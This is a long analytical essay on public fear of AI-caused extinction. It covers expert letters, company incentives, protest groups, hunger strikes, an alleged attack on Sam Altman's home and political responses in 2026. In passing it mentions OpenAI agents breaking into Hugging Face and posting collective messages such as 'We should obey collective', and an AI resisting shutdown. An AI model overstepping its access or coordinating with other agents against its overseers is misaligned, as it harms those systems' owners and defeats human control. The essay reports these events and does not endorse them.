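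Employees of AI companies signed a letter of their own in July 2026. Employees are useful witnesses because some of them have seen models that outsiders haven't, and because they may anger their employer by speaking up. But they often own company shares, and colleagues who spend every day together may have talked one another into the same opinion.

No letter can show what most experts think. If 500 out of 20,000 researchers sign, the other 19,500 include people who disagree, people who dislike petitions and people who never saw it. Surveys measure expert opinion better, despite their low response rates. The four letters are also less independent than they look, since the same institute organised three of them and many people signed more than one.

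### Whether companies gain from alarm

Critics say that AI companies spread fear because it benefits them. *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, 2024) ran in the Observer under a headline that accused technology giants of "inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny". Transformer describes a tactic it calls safety-washing, in which company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and then say they must build it quickly, before someone less responsible does.

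Besides attracting investors and recruits, alarm could lead to rules that suit large companies. If the government required a $20 million safety test for every new model, each test would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with $40 million. The large company could sincerely support the rule, and the rule could be a good one, but it would still remove some of the company's rivals.

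The companies did not invent the fear, however. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines improved, "the catastrophe" of their dominance would come "nearer and nearer". Yudkowsky's institute had been working on the danger for five years when DeepMind was founded and for ten when OpenAI was. In several cases the fear came first and helped lead to the company's founding. The idea therefore did not originate as commercial publicity, but companies can still exploit it.

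Warnings can also drive away a company's customers and invite regulation. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for anything unflattering. A former researcher there said claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its drawbacks. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply profits from alarm, though the sources are unnamed. Perhaps companies benefit from vague warnings about future superintelligence but not from specific findings about products they sell, in which case those findings deserve more trust.

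A warning is better evidence of danger if the speaker loses something by giving it than if the speaker gains. Suppose a chief executive would warn of extinction with 90% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't, because warnings please investors. His warning would multiply the odds of danger by 1.5, raising a 10% estimate to about 14%. Suppose also that one particular employee would resign in protest and lose her shares with 5% probability if the danger were real and 1% if it weren't. Her resignation would multiply the odds by 5, raising the same 10% estimate to about 36%.

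That second figure applies only to an employee we picked in advance. In a company of 2,000 people, the same probabilities would produce about 20 resignations even if there were no danger, so hearing about one of them is much weaker evidence. Coxon gave up unvested shares, which is a reason to think he is sincere but not much evidence of what his former colleagues believe.

#### Optimists' interests

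Anyone who discounts warnings because of money should discount reassurance too. Investors in AI would lose a great deal if governments halted the most advanced work. David Sacks, who blames a doomer industry for the public's dislike of AI, is an investor. So is Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* dismissed the fear of extinction. Their financial interest makes their reassurance weaker evidence that AI is safe, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

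People on both sides have smaller financial interests in the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI is a normal technology, sell one called *AI Snake Oil*.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's largest donors, led Anthropic's first big funding round. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* says that money for effective altruist causes may soon rise sharply, partly because staff and investors are selling shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Organisations that warn about AI may therefore come to depend on the value of the companies that build it. Donors pay these organisations to work on the danger, which gives them a reason to exaggerate it, but depending on the shares would also give them a reason not to ask for a ban that would make those shares worthless.

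### Gebru and Torres's criticism

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work on AI ethics at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in a 2024 paper in First Monday that a bundle of related ideologies drives both the race to build AGI and the fear of it. They think the profit motive leaves much of this unexplained. They call the bundle TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, extropians want to overcome death and other natural limits, singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform everything, cosmists want intelligence to spread through space, and longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a moral priority.

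Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took from it the belief that superintelligence will bring either utopia or destruction. On this view, the threat of destruction makes them want to build it first. Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle's ideas about intelligence to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement. They would prefer engineers to build systems for specific purposes, such as diagnosing a disease, because such systems are easier to test and control.

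Torres's historical claim is largely right about the companies. Campos and Schiff, who are much more sympathetic to the field, also describe close ties between its founders and the early AGI companies. But Torres goes too far in claiming that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI. Turing, Wiener and Good discussed machines that could outthink people long before most of these movements existed.

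The charge about eugenics is a reason to ask whose interests a powerful AI would serve if people in this movement controlled it. Transformer notes that LessWrong has hosted posts on "techno-eugenics", so the worry isn't only about the distant past. But the charge doesn't justify rejecting the argument that an AI with an unintended goal might resist being switched off. Statisticians still use the standard measure of correlation because it works, even though Karl Pearson, who developed it, was a committed eugenicist.

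Another reply is that the bundle groups people who want opposite things. The futurist Ray Kurzweil looks forward to merging with machines, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop superintelligence from being built. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. *Views on AI aren't binary* similarly criticizes sorting everyone into two opposed camps. Still, most of this group share the assumption that superintelligence is possible and would change everything.

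The criticism is strongest on which harms count. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but what deserves attention while we are alive depends partly on how likely extinction is and partly on values. Longtermists give great weight to people who don't yet exist, and someone who rejects that will find extinction less important than they do.

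But someone who cares only about people alive today can still worry about extinction. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion of us, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths. So the dispute is about whether 1% is a reasonable estimate, and we can't settle that by studying the history of an ideology.

Silva builds on Gebru and Torres to argue that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people because of the movement's intellectual roots. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers in the study mentioned race, but this is partly a result of the method. The language models had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally have counted as ethics rather than safety.

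Silva's evidence about company policies is stronger. Most of the leading developers' safety frameworks say what the company will do if a model could help to build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape control, but most have no such provision for discrimination. A company's definition of safety can therefore leave out harms that people already suffer. The evidence doesn't show why, and a company might omit these harms because other policies cover them or because fixing them is expensive.

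Frazier (2024) points out in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the community's influence on government policy is also uncertain. That year, a group of US senators published a plan for AI with a section on safeguards, but the plan made headlines for its emphasis on innovation.

### Five opinions or one

When many experts in a small community agree, it matters whether they reached their views independently. Ahmed said that recruits to AI safety tend to come from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics and physics, and to read the same few books.

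Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. She then hears five experts say the danger is serious. Suppose also that each expert's opinion, taken alone, is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

| Where the five opinions come from | Calculation | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
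| Two independent sources | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| One source, which all five repeat | 3 | 3 to 99 | 3% |

She hears five experts in every row, but the conclusion she should draw ranges from a small risk to a probable disaster. If all five are relying on *Superintelligence*, she has learned only Bostrom's view and that five people accept it.

The same goes for optimists. Suppose another reader starts out thinking there is a 71% chance of catastrophe and hears five experts say there is nothing to fear, each of whom alone would cut his odds to a third of what they were. If the experts are independent, his estimate should fall to 1%. If all five are repeating LeCun's argument that machines have no desire to dominate, his odds should fall only once, from 243:99 to 81:99, which leaves his estimate at 45%.

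Real opinions usually fall somewhere in between. An expert who checks each step of the argument in Bostrom's book and accepts it adds some support, because she might have found a mistake. Hinton said in 2023 that he had become more worried because AI was improving much faster than he had expected. That reason didn't come from the book, although he had surely heard its arguments too. Sceptics also have different reasons. Thorstad doubts an intelligence explosion because of how research works, while LeCun's argument is about what machines would want, so their two opinions together count for more than two versions of the same argument.

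A reader can often find out how independent experts' opinions are by asking each expert what would change their mind. If five pessimists would all stop worrying once somebody refuted instrumental convergence, their views count as close to one opinion. But if one of them would still worry because of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, he has at least one reason the others don't.

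## The groups that protest and campaign against advanced AI

Far more people tell pollsters that they fear extinction from AI than protest against AI. The groups that try to turn this fear into pressure on companies and governments are small and new. PauseAI, the oldest of the five best-known groups, dates from May 2023, and the youngest began campaigning in January 2026. Researchers and donors first spread the worry among specialists, and these groups have since spread it to people such as bartenders and children's illustrators. The groups are therefore a result of pessimism about AI and may also cause more of it.

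### What turns a worry into a movement

The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that discontent is much more common than organised protest, and that whether a movement grows depends largely on resources such as money, staff and experienced campaigners. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The British group Pull the Plug has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. It also draws on the climate movement, since one of its founders, Frieda Lurken, co-founded Extinction Rebellion. A few rich donors can pay for staff and publicity before a group has many members, so a professional-looking campaign is weak evidence of wide support.

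A movement also needs to frame its cause persuasively. David Snow and Robert Benford, two other sociologists, divided this work into three parts: saying what the problem is and who is to blame, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to act. The activist Guido Reichstadter blames the companies. "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing," he told Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. The usual remedy is a pause or a ban. The third part is harder, because it isn't obvious what an ordinary person can do about a superintelligence.

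Sudden events can give people that reason. The sociologist James Jasper calls an event a moral shock if it disturbs people so much that they look for a way to act, even if they know nobody in the movement. With Jane Poulsen, he found that American animal-rights groups recruited many strangers through moral shocks, while campaigners against nuclear power relied more on people who already knew one another. The break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation are the obvious candidates for moral shocks about AI, but people disturbed by such events can be recruited only if there is a group for them to join.

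### Five groups compared

| Group | Aim | Main tactics | Attitude to breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A worldwide pause on the most advanced AI until developers know how to make it safe | Marches, petitions, public education, lobbying | Rejects it |
| PauseAI US | A pause, won by democratic means | Demonstrations and meetings with members of Congress | Rejects it |
| Stop AI | A permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence | Blocking entrances, chaining doors shut, protests at company offices | Accepts it if non-violent |
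| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on how Britain uses AI | Marches and interruptions of industry events | Advocates non-violent direct action |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Lobbying and sponsored videos | Campaigns by lawful means |

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By October 2026 it had groups in 17 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist. She says the organisation vets volunteers and tightly controls its message.

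Stop AI grew out of a dispute about tactics. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who had been involved in PauseAI, wanted to break the law peacefully. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They launched Stop AI in 2024, and its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. In November 2025 an investigator for their defence walked on stage during a public talk by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and served him with a subpoena to appear at their trial. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury had considered the threat of extinction. But a jury in such a case has to decide whether the defendants broke the law, and it could do that without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

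Despite its name, Pull the Plug describes itself in its *About Us* as neither against technology nor "anti-AI", and it asks the government to let juries of ordinary people decide how Britain should use AI. It had about 300 members in October 2026, mostly aged between 20 and 40. That month, three or four of them got into a technology industry dinner at a London hotel, unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out of the room.

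ControlAI, which pays popular YouTube channels to cover the danger, depends much less on crowds. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The five groups are hard to rank by size because the figures for them, such as 300 members, branches in 17 countries and 1.6 million views of a video, are quite different measures.

### The hunger strikes

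On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and stopped eating. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that he allowed himself vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, and a third man took part that month. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days.

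A hunger strike can put pressure on its target or draw attention to a cause. Morgan (2026), who later interviewed Reichstadter, reports that neither company responded, so the pressure failed. Anthropic was unlikely to abandon its business because of one man's hunger strike, particularly as it believes that less careful rivals would carry on without it. The Verge, Business Insider and other outlets covered the strikes, but that doesn't show that readers became more worried.

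Reichstadter's 30-day fast is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because he had never worked at Anthropic and knew nothing about its models that other outsiders couldn't find out. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of danger, because he had helped to train the systems he was warning about.

The strikes may have done more to bring organisers together than to convert the public. In March 2026 Trazzi helped organise a march in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race, and Reichstadter joined it. According to Futurism, Trazzi claimed it was the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

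*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a new hunger strike outside Anthropic by Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old who was on his tenth day without food on 2 December. Pho also points to a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. This gap is compatible with sincere belief, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 50% has no reason to starve herself or block a door unless she thinks it will help, and many advocates think it would do harm.

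### The marches in London and the plan for Washington

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta and Google. The groups wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300 and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and reports Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people.

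Many of the marchers told Transformer they had come because of data centres, water, and the theft of artists' work rather than extinction. One illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that existing models were anywhere near catastrophic, but when asked for his main concern he mentioned being turned into a paperclip.

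PauseAI claimed in its press release for the march that most experts put the chance of extinction at between 10 and 50% if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. The surveys only partly support this. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more, but some of them answered above 50%, and the question did not assume that anyone would build a superintelligence. That assumption would probably raise the estimates, though nobody knows by how much. A marcher who heard the claim could easily think that experts agree more than they do.

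PauseAI UK organised another London march in November 2026. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reports that hundreds of people took part. That could mean 200 or 900, so we can't tell whether the march was bigger than February's, though one might expect it to have been much bigger because it came after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning. The newspaper quotes three marchers, who all feared extinction or a loss of human control, but three people chosen by a reporter can't show what the rest of the crowd thought.

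Pull the Plug plans to hold its own march, March Against the Machines, on 5 December. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage among the reasons to go, but doesn't mention extinction. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* says the march will include migrants, climate activists, DJs and a procession from Notting Hill Carnival. A large crowd would be evidence that people are unhappy about AI, but it would give very little indication of how many fear that AI will kill them.

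Yudkowsky and Soares have planned a march solely about superintelligence. The website for their book asks readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. The condition is sensible because it lets people commit without the risk of crossing the country to join a tiny crowd. But 100,000 is more than 300 times the number PauseAI counted in London in February, and pledging is much easier than travelling to Washington. If a fifth of those who pledged turned up, the march would still have 20,000 people. In April 2026, PauseAI US held a smaller demonstration on Capitol Hill and met with members of Congress.

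### What the sign-up figures show

PauseAI says that volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The figures appear in an October newspaper report that the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva reposted, and in a Croatian article, srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, which attributes them to the Guardian. Both articles rely on PauseAI's own count, and the group has a reason to publicise its best week.

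Taken at face value, the figures imply about 50 sign-ups a week before the break-in and nearly 14 times as many in the week of the warning. We would expect such a rise if these events were moral shocks. But PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, and protests recruit people too. Evan Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon and the heavy news coverage, which both came within days of the post, may also have increased sign-ups.

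PauseAI could separate some of these causes using the time and country of each sign-up. If sign-ups jumped within hours of Coxon's post in countries where PauseAI had no protest planned, the post was probably the main cause. If they jumped mostly in the three cities on the days of the protests, that would suggest that organisers and leaflets mattered more. PauseAI could also ask volunteers how they heard of the group.

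Even if Coxon's warning caused the jump, it may not have made anyone more pessimistic. If two million people already thought AI might kill everyone, and the warning prompted 600 of them to sign up, sign-ups would soar without anyone changing their opinion. Sign-ups are also a poor measure of how many people stay. If one volunteer in ten were still active six months later, the record week would have brought in about 68 lasting recruits.

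Groups with other worries can recruit just as well. According to the same newspaper report, a Scottish countryside charity that opposes data centres grew its supporter list from 400 to 4,000.

### Why people join and whether it makes them more pessimistic

Emma, the 28-year-old bartender who filmed Pull the Plug's interruption of the London dinner, had never taken direct action before. She said in an interview that her alarm grew over the summer of 2026, first because of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and then because of Coxon. She said it is easy to "fall into a spiral that it's too late", and she wanted to show others that they could confront technology executives.

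Reichstadter's worry developed much more slowly. He told Morgan that the danger first occurred to him at college and became more concrete when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Earlier that year he had held a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. He knew how to protest before he turned to AI, as did the Pull the Plug members who came from Just Stop Oil.

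Others rely on experts. Chris, a 33-year-old at the November march, told the news agency Anadolu that the danger sounds "very crazy and very science fiction", but that many knowledgeable people warn superintelligence could be one or two years away, as Yeni Şafak reports. Relying on experts is a reasonable way for a non-specialist to form an opinion, but his presence on the march is not additional evidence that they are right.

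People tidy up their reasons when they recall them, and reporters choose the most quotable ones. Emma may be right about what alarmed her, but we can't know whether she would have joined if the break-in hadn't happened that summer.

Joining these groups could plausibly make people more pessimistic. Joseph Miller, who suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI UK, said that people he met while leafleting in Brixton were worried about schools and sloppy office work, and that young people were more likely to mention AI "killing everyone". Someone who joins because she is worried about AI's effect on her daughter's homework may then spend her weekends with people who think superintelligence could arrive before her daughter leaves school. She will hear more arguments for the danger than against it, and her new friends may see doubt as a lack of commitment. Someone who has given up a career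 for the cause also has a strong reason not to conclude that doing so was a mistake.

A group can also become more pessimistic without any member changing their mind. Suppose five members put the chance of extinction at 10% and five put it at 50%, for an average of 30%. If three of the less worried members leave, the average rises to about 39%.

Membership might also make people feel better, even if they don't think the danger is any smaller. Maxime Fournes, a former deep-learning engineer who runs PauseAI's global organisation, said the surge of interest after the worrying news gave him hope that "we could actually survive this situation". He was still just as convinced that the danger was real, but more optimistic that people would prevent it. Emma also seems to have joined partly to feel less hopeless.

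To find out which effect is stronger, a group could ask new volunteers for their estimates when they sign up and again six months later. It would need a comparison group, because news during those months could raise everyone's estimates. If PauseAI had more applicants than it could train, it could choose at random who started first and compare them with those still waiting.

### Whether radicals help or harm the moderates

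Fournes thinks direct action is "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies present the whole movement as criminal. This would be an example of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most confrontational members help or harm its moderate ones. Radicals might turn people against the cause, as Fournes expects, or make the moderates look reasonable by comparison.

Research on other movements supports both possibilities:

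- In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines found that donations from outsiders to moderate American civil-rights groups had risen during the 1960s as militant groups became more prominent. Much else happened in those years that could have moved donors, such as television pictures of police attacking peaceful marchers.
- Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in experiments published in 2022. People supported a moderate climate or animal-rights group more after reading about another group in the same movement that used radical tactics. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.
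- In November 2022 Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. Researchers, some of them from Social Change Lab, surveyed about 1,400 Britons before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, though the study had no randomly chosen comparison group.
- Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied mass non-violent campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006. They found no general benefit from having an armed group fighting for the same goal, and some evidence that armed groups reduced the number of people who took part peacefully.
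- Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white American voters towards the Republicans, which may have decided that year's presidential election.

Peaceful disruption therefore seems to help moderates at least sometimes, while violence looks much more likely to hurt them. Fournes may be too pessimistic about peaceful disruption. Nobody seems to have tested any of this on AI campaign groups, which are far less well known to the public than Friends of the Earth.

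Radical groups can help moderate ones only if people can tell them apart, which may be hard when PauseAI and Stop AI have such similar names. It also isn't clear who counts as moderate. A civil servant drafting a testing requirement for AI models may see PauseAI as the radical group, and its marches could then make the requirement look mild.

The law has already begun to raise the cost of direct action. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, became what the reposted newspaper report calls the first anti-AI protester believed to have been jailed for direct action. (Reichstadter had been in a San Francisco jail the previous December, accused of breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, so the record depends on what one counts.)

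### Threats and the attack at Sam Altman's home

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder, had threatened to go to its offices and "murder people", according to Goldman. That is an allegation by the callers, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both him and Reichstadter in 2025 and has always been non-violent. (Morgan reports that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes.)

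The most serious case dates from 10 April 2026. Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, threw a petrol bomb at his home, then struck the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) reports that the police found him with kerosene and a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. He also faces a state charge of attempted murder.

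He has pleaded not guilty. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters in April that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, and that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

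Two of the campaign groups have published accounts of their contact with him. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined the group's public server on the chat service Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one that they thought ambiguous. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI says that he joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

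Both groups have an interest in distancing themselves from him, so the records themselves would be better evidence than the groups' accounts. PauseAI did volunteer the awkward detail that a moderator had begun deleting his messages before colleagues realised investigators might need them. PauseAI's main funder, the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

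### Whether talk of extinction encourages violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who also criticises the press for spreading panic about AI, told Goldman that when people such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, young and anxious followers can turn to extreme action even if nobody tells them to. Altman made a milder version of the point on the day of the attack, with an appeal to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

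Most people think it is right to use force against someone who is about to commit mass murder. If campaigners persuade a person that a few executives are about to kill everyone, he may conclude that attacking them is self-defence.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who himself fears extinction from AI, argues in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence is immoral and useless, and that nothing does more harm to the cause. Killing one executive would not stop an AI company, let alone its rivals, and it would turn the public against the people asking for a pause. This is a good argument, but a person experiencing psychosis may not be able to follow it.

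PauseAI argues that peaceful groups prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, wants to give people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, said it would be wrong to blame the attacks on the mere existence of such groups. He compares them with the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century who, he says, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. He expects anti-AI violence to increase if governments ignore demands for more say over the technology.

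Some violence over AI has motives other than fear of extinction. In the past year, far-left and anarchist groups in France and Germany have claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure, citing both AI and the climate crisis.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Elmore is right that her members are peaceful, but Weiss-Blatt could also be right that the message contributes to attacks. Tens of millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. But if the message moved one listener in 20 million to violence, an audience of 100 million would include five attackers.

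One case can't show whether frightening messages about AI lead to attacks. Moreno-Gama's lawyers blame his illness, and a person with psychosis might have found another target if he had never heard of AI. Both the illness and the messages could have contributed. To estimate the effect of the messages, researchers would have to compare people who were equally unwell and differed only in what they had heard about AI, which would be very difficult with so few attacks.

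If talk of extinction does encourage violence, that is a reason to speak carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real. Campaigners can state how uncertain they are, describe lawful ways to act, and avoid calling particular people murderers. Stop AI has moved somewhat in this direction. Its banners used to read "AI Will Kill Us All", but it stopped focusing only on extinction under Matthew Hall, whom it elected as leader in the autumn of 2025. Hall's reason was that very frightened people tend to "shut down", a concern more about recruitment than violence.

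PauseAI's claim to prevent violence is just as hard to check. If the charges against Moreno-Gama are true, he had contact with two non-violent groups and neither stopped him. But if attending a meeting turned someone else away from violence, there would be no police report of it.

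## How politicians, allied causes and opponents responded

Politicians took up the fear of extinction from AI before there was much of a protest movement to press them. In May 2023, when PauseAI had only just started, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss risks that included "existential threats". In the United States, the fear became a major political issue only in the autumn of 2026, alongside much larger opposition to data centres.

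### Britain in 2023

In March 2023 the British government planned to leave AI to existing regulators and pass no new law. But in November Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union warned in a joint declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. He also set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models.

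*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the government changed its approach in response to a sense of crisis. Many people had begun to describe AI as a threat to humanity after companies released powerful generative models in late 2022 and early 2023.

The dates fit this explanation. But Sunak also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and a summit with their leaders served that aim. A study of one government can't show what that government would have done if the warnings had been only about jobs or deepfakes.

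Fear of extinction changed what the government studied more than what companies had to do. That October, Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, and companies voluntarily let the institute test their models. The institute has lasted, though, and it was one of the bodies that reported misconduct by AI agents in 2026.

### Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* reports that he quoted messages from the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in, such as "We should obey collective."

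He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the full bill on 23 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would

- permanently ban the development of superintelligence
- pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
- require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system
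- punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' announcement, it includes any AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* cites a summary of the bill that also includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI. On the day of Sanders's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, might already qualify as AGI. Under the summary's wording, the permanent ban could therefore arguably cover an existing product.

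Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path. But the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

### The assembly and the accord

On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people heard Bernie Sanders and then Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Actors, religious leaders, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

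Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI companies had too much power, but on little else. Sanders hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories and stop exchanges of chips and knowledge with China. Those aims conflict, because a treaty would require each side to share some information to show that it was complying. Bannon also told the audience, "We're not doomers." *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

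Trump had already dismissed the companies' warnings as exaggerated, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). He said guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. He also argued that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Later that month he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and outside auditors assess safety. The outside audits resemble the evaluation Dario Amodei had proposed, but a company could ignore findings it disliked.

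### Data centres and the November elections

Opposition to data centres was much easier to see at the ballot box than fear of extinction. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 41 local measures were on ballots in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and that voters sided against the industry in 40. According to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. (Other trackers give slightly different counts.)

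Communities that hold such votes are usually already angry about a data centre, so a score of 40 to 1 exaggerates how united the country is. But opposition is widespread. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, cites an NBC exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports big majorities against local construction.

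Opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills, water and the environment. They also complain that the centres provide few permanent jobs in return for state subsidies, and some fear that they will help companies collect personal information. Supporters reply that data centres bring investment to places that need it and run services people use every day, such as satellite navigation and Netflix. One pollster found that the argument about everyday services persuaded few people in his focus groups. Participants pointed out that those services already worked.

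Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) says that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost despite having promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres.

It is hard to tell how many votes data centres moved. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters said data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI drove only 1% of votes. Both figures could be right if Cygnal counted only each voter's main reason, but neither measures fear of extinction.

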